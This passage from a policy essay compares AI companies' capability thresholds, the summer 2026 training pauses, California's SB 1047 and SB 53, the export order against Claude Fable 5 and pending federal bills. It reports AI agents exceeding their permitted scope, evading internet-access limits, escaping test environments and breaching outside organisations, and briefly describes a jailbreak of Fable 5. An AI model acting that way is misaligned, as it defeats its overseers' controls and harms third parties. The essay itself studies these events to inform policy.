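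The designation had consequences, but OpenAI still released the model. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full hacking ability to a small group of testers, according to Axios in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" (September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These restrictions matter because an early version, tested without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, as The Next Web reported in "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026).

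OpenAI went from its first High release in this field to its first Critical model in about seven months, much less than the 24 months that Transformer said lawmakers might need.

OpenAI also has an escape clause, which lets it reduce its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly admit that it is reducing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Neither company appears to have publicly invoked its clause.

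### The pauses of summer 2026

From July to September 2026, several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their work. OpenAI described its August pauses in "Path to Astra", and Anthropic described its own in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026). The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September pause in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", and Reuters covered OpenAI's cancelled model release in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports".

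| What stopped | What it followed | Did a capability threshold trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal work on Astra without stronger controls, from 7 August | Evidence that Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | The July break-in at Hugging Face and the warning about Astra | Unclear |
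| Anthropic's external cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Breaches of outside organisations during badly configured tests | No |
| OpenAI's other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, in late September | An agent in training getting around limits on internet access | No |
| OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No |

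Most of these decisions followed things AI systems had done, but capability thresholds measure only ability. A model can ignore its instructions even if it falls short of every threshold. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks by then, so the framework could not have triggered the company's pause.

Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy. The summer's pauses do not clearly prove him wrong, since those with a known length lasted only weeks and most had other causes. But they do show that companies will stop some of their work without waiting for rivals. Incidents may also persuade sceptics more than test scores do, but an incident may mean that an AI system has already harmed someone.

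### Different lines for the same danger

A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by drawing it in a different place. Anterola and colleagues set out the wording that three leading companies used in mid-2026:

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add harm "at severe scale" |
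| New biological or chemical weapons | Significant help towards damage far beyond that of Covid-19 | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the engineering without people | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High for automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, Critical for attacks on well-defended ones with little or no human help | Enough help with major attacks to add harm "at severe scale" |
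| Automated AI research | Progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of AI | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating" |

These differences mattered in April 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's policy required nothing for Mythos Preview, which completed the attack more often. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which any model that completes the attack even once would need stronger safeguards.

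Agreeing on wording may not help much either. All three companies describe the danger of known weapons in similar terms, but Anthropic has admitted that its wording is too vague to judge confidently whether a model meets it. Anthropic also wrote in April that, on a literal reading of its threshold for new weapons, many models already gave experts "significant help". It said that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording.

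In June, Anthropic wrote in "System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5" that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic had updated the threshold by the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It announced the problem beforehand, which was better than changing the wording quietly. But outsiders cannot independently tell whether Anthropic fixed a bad definition or changed the threshold because it was inconvenient.

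The thresholds for automated research look further apart than they are. Suppose that AI speeds up progress by a factor *k* for *m* months. The extra progress, measured in months at the normal rate, is

(*k* − 1) × *m*.

Anthropic's threshold of double the normal speed over a year amounts to 12 months of extra progress (1 × 12). OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal speed for several months also amounts to 12 extra months (4 × 3), if "several months" means three. But a company could stay at three times its normal speed for years without reaching OpenAI's threshold.

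Anterola and colleagues tried the calculation on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen by 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year in an earlier period. That is 2.7 times as fast, above Anthropic's required speed and well below OpenAI's. The 2.7 figure depends on a few scores read from a chart, and the calculation cannot show how much of the acceleration AI caused.

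### The threshold that Anthropic declared in November

METR's investigation produced a closer estimate in November. It put the growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's threshold is 2, so even a researcher with unusual access to the company's data could not tell from this figure alone whether the company had crossed it. The ambiguity that had arisen over biology now also applied to automated research.

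People who saw the same evidence drew somewhat different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

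On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

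A company that declares a threshold met based on a forecast has more time to prepare, but it also brings back the disagreement about the speed of progress that thresholds were supposed to avoid. Someone who expects progress to stall could look at the same models and conclude that Anthropic had not crossed any threshold.

The consequences were much milder than they would have been a year before. Anthropic had previously defined its highest research threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress, and Karnofsky thought this was one of the thresholds that would force the company to pause or slow down alone. Under version 3.0, reaching it commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. This fits his claim that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold when the penalty is smaller. But Anthropic also had a legal duty to tell investors about important risks, and METR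 had published its findings only five days earlier, so the lighter penalty may not have been the reason for the disclosure.

When Anthropic delayed training and paused general releases twenty days later, its executives chose to do roughly what the old policy might have required.

Companies have put in place the safeguards, such as classifiers, monitoring and restricted access, that they could build alone while still selling their models. Anthropic revised its promises to stop, and to build security beyond its reach, before it declared that the threshold for automated research had been met. People with long timelines can be somewhat reassured that precautionary safeguards were affordable and did not halt development. People with short timelines got the safeguards they wanted against novices seeking weapons, but many of them worry more about automated research, where they now depend on what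 Anthropic's executives decide at the time.

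## Thresholds in legislation

A company cannot rewrite a law when a threshold comes close, as it can with its own safety policy. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill for AI models larger than any known at the time. People who thought the dangers were remote fought the bill, even though they could have expected it to change little for years, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill for models of the same size, which suggests that the threshold had not been the main obstacle.

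### The objections to SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations, about 330 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would also have made companies liable for harm their models caused, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

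But computing power is easy to forecast, so the threshold worked rather like a date. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run of 2023 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and that the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate they would double, and reach the bill's threshold, in

log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 years.

A company therefore had to expect the bill's duties soon, even if it thought dangerous capabilities were decades away.

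Most of the prominent objections had little to do with when those capabilities would arrive. Fei-Fei Li argued that liability and the shutdown requirement would hurt open models, universities and small developers, a harm that wouldn't depend on how fast AI progressed. LeCun came closer to an objection about timing, since he dismissed the existential risks behind the bill as an illusion and thinks AI of the kind its supporters feared is still far off.

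Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and Scott Peters, told Newsom that they would support a veto. They complained that the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist yet, and that it focused on extreme scenarios at the expense of harms people could already see. The complaint about standards concerns the pace of safety science rather than the pace of AI, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2027 could still agree that nobody yet had a reliable test for it.

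In his veto message, which Mowshowitz printed in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not claim that the danger was far off either, but he objected to judging models by their size. The Hill quotes his warning that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting, and he cited the burden on California's AI companies, according to Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*.

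A capability threshold would have covered the small models that worried Newsom, since it applies to any model that tests show to be dangerous. But small developers would then have had to run the tests, adding to the burden he complained about.

### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this encouraged Wiener to do the same in his next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

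Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents. Employees who raise concerns get more protection. Wiener left out SB 1047's mandatory shutdown capability, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and its liability rules.

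Newsom kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards it, along with the original training. Newsom accepted the focus on large models that he had criticised a year before. He may have thought this focus did less harm in a law about disclosure, but the simplest explanation is that SB 53 required much less of companies.

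SB 53's milder terms do not seem to have won over many legislators. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and SB 53 by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Both votes were close to the party split in the Senate, so senators' party probably mattered more than their forecasts of AI progress.

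Supporters of SB 1047, the stricter bill, made most of the concessions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called its veto a setback for responsible AI development (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Encode and Economic Security California Action then sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

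SB 53 contains capability thresholds, but the companies write them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must disclose more about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also follow the framework they publish, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. This is close to what Transformer preferred in 2024.

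SB 53 gives people with short timelines only limited protection, because a company may change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law left Anthropic free to withdraw the promise openly, although it discouraged breaking it quietly.

### Why laws count operations and revenue

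*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on computing power, capabilities and risk. Computing power is a very imperfect guide to danger, but developers can measure it easily and predict it early. Capabilities are a better guide, but measuring them requires testing. A risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, would be best in theory, but today's estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. The paper therefore recommends using computing power as a first filter to find models that need scrutiny, and capability thresholds to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

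Legislators have practical reasons to stop at the first filter. A company needs to know whether a law applies before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and a court can check a count of operations or a company's accounts. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a model gives novices "significant help" with weapons, since Anthropic has admitted that it cannot confidently judge this itself.

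The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. It classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if the model has high-impact capabilities, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation to the category. New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).

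| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| SB 53, basic duties | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents |
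| SB 53, full duties | The same developers, if their revenue also exceeds $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Large developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours |

These triggers miss some dangerous models. At the rate of improvement that supporters of a conditional pause assumed in 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take only 10²⁵ in 2028. It would then fall outside SB 53 but be just as dangerous.

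A revenue test protects small companies, but it may also exempt a well-funded start-up that has no product and therefore no revenue. A draft federal bill from Anthropic partly addresses this by adding a research budget test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

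The larger loss is that operations and revenue determine who must comply but do not show when a danger has arrived. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act names a capability at which every developer must stop. In terms of the earlier calculation, these laws impose a modest standing cost and let each company choose its safeguards at the threshold, which makes them easier for people with long timelines to accept. They also resemble the list of immediate measures that AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agreed on, which did not settle how to respond to strong AGI.

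### The order that halted Claude Fable 5

The American government's most drastic action against an AI model in 2026 used none of these triggers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that export controls would apply to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. To comply, it took both models offline for all customers (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*).

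National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

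Mowshowitz is more critical of the government. In *AI #173*, he writes that Amazon had told officials about the jailbreak, which was to ask Fable 5 to fix a piece of code. He says the older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses. If he is right, a capability threshold for finding such weaknesses would have applied to all three models or to none.

The government first let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed the national security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI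 models*). Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic named a test the models had passed.

Neither side cited a previously agreed threshold. Ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to develop a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that Trump's executive order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

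Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His administration still halted two models over a more immediate danger, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. This gives people with long timelines a reason to want thresholds regardless of their forecasts, because companies can plan for a published rule but not for a sudden order. People with short timelines learned that the government can act within hours, though they have no assurance that it will act on the dangers they fear most.

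### Federal bills in autumn 2026

Several bills in Congress would allow or require the government to restrict models under stated conditions. None had become law by 1 December.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What would trigger a restriction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committees, while Trahan works on a new version |
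| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A serious incident | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Listed dangerous capabilities for the ban, 10²⁵ operations for a temporary pause | In committee in both chambers |
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | A government review that finds dangerous capabilities | In House committees |
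| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican), Don Beyer (Democrat) | A "serious and immediate danger" | Outline only |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | The ability to carry out recursive self-improvement | Planned |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to an if-then commitment. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency might let a dangerous one through.

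The FRONTIER Act's emergency power uses a risk threshold. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Disagreement about forecasts could easily affect this decision too. A secretary who considers loss of control a hoax would hardly ever find an imminent risk of it, while one who expects superintelligence within two years might find one in every major new model.

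Anthropic's draft bill leaves less to the secretary's judgement. Baker Botts reports that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. These conditions would have made an order like the one against Fable 5 much harder to issue. Amodei's later principles for a law would instead let a regulator choose capability thresholds.

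A bill from Sanders and Casar would ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans and help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Crowell & Moring also lists the capacity to break into secured systems. AI models have already deceived people and broken into companies' networks, so on a broad reading the ban could apply to existing models. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers passed that level years ago, so the bill would work much like an immediate pause. Several AI company employees endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but the head of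 the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that shares many of the concerns behind the bill, wanted a "more measured approach".

The Kill Switch Act covers only AI systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in response to the attack on Hugging Face, two days after OpenAI disclosed it. The bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

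Sponsors tend to justify these bills with events rather than forecasts. In her office's statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted a supporter of the FRONTIER Act who mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week.

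Two of the eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 have since backed federal bills. Peters is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Khanna co-sponsored the superintelligence ban, which is much stricter than the bill he opposed. Conditional wording is unlikely to explain Khanna's change, because SB 1047 did not cover existing models and the ban might. The events of 2026 are a more plausible explanation, though both men may also prefer federal law to state law.

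The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is whether it should override state AI laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the original bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315. Trahan now wants to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

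Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
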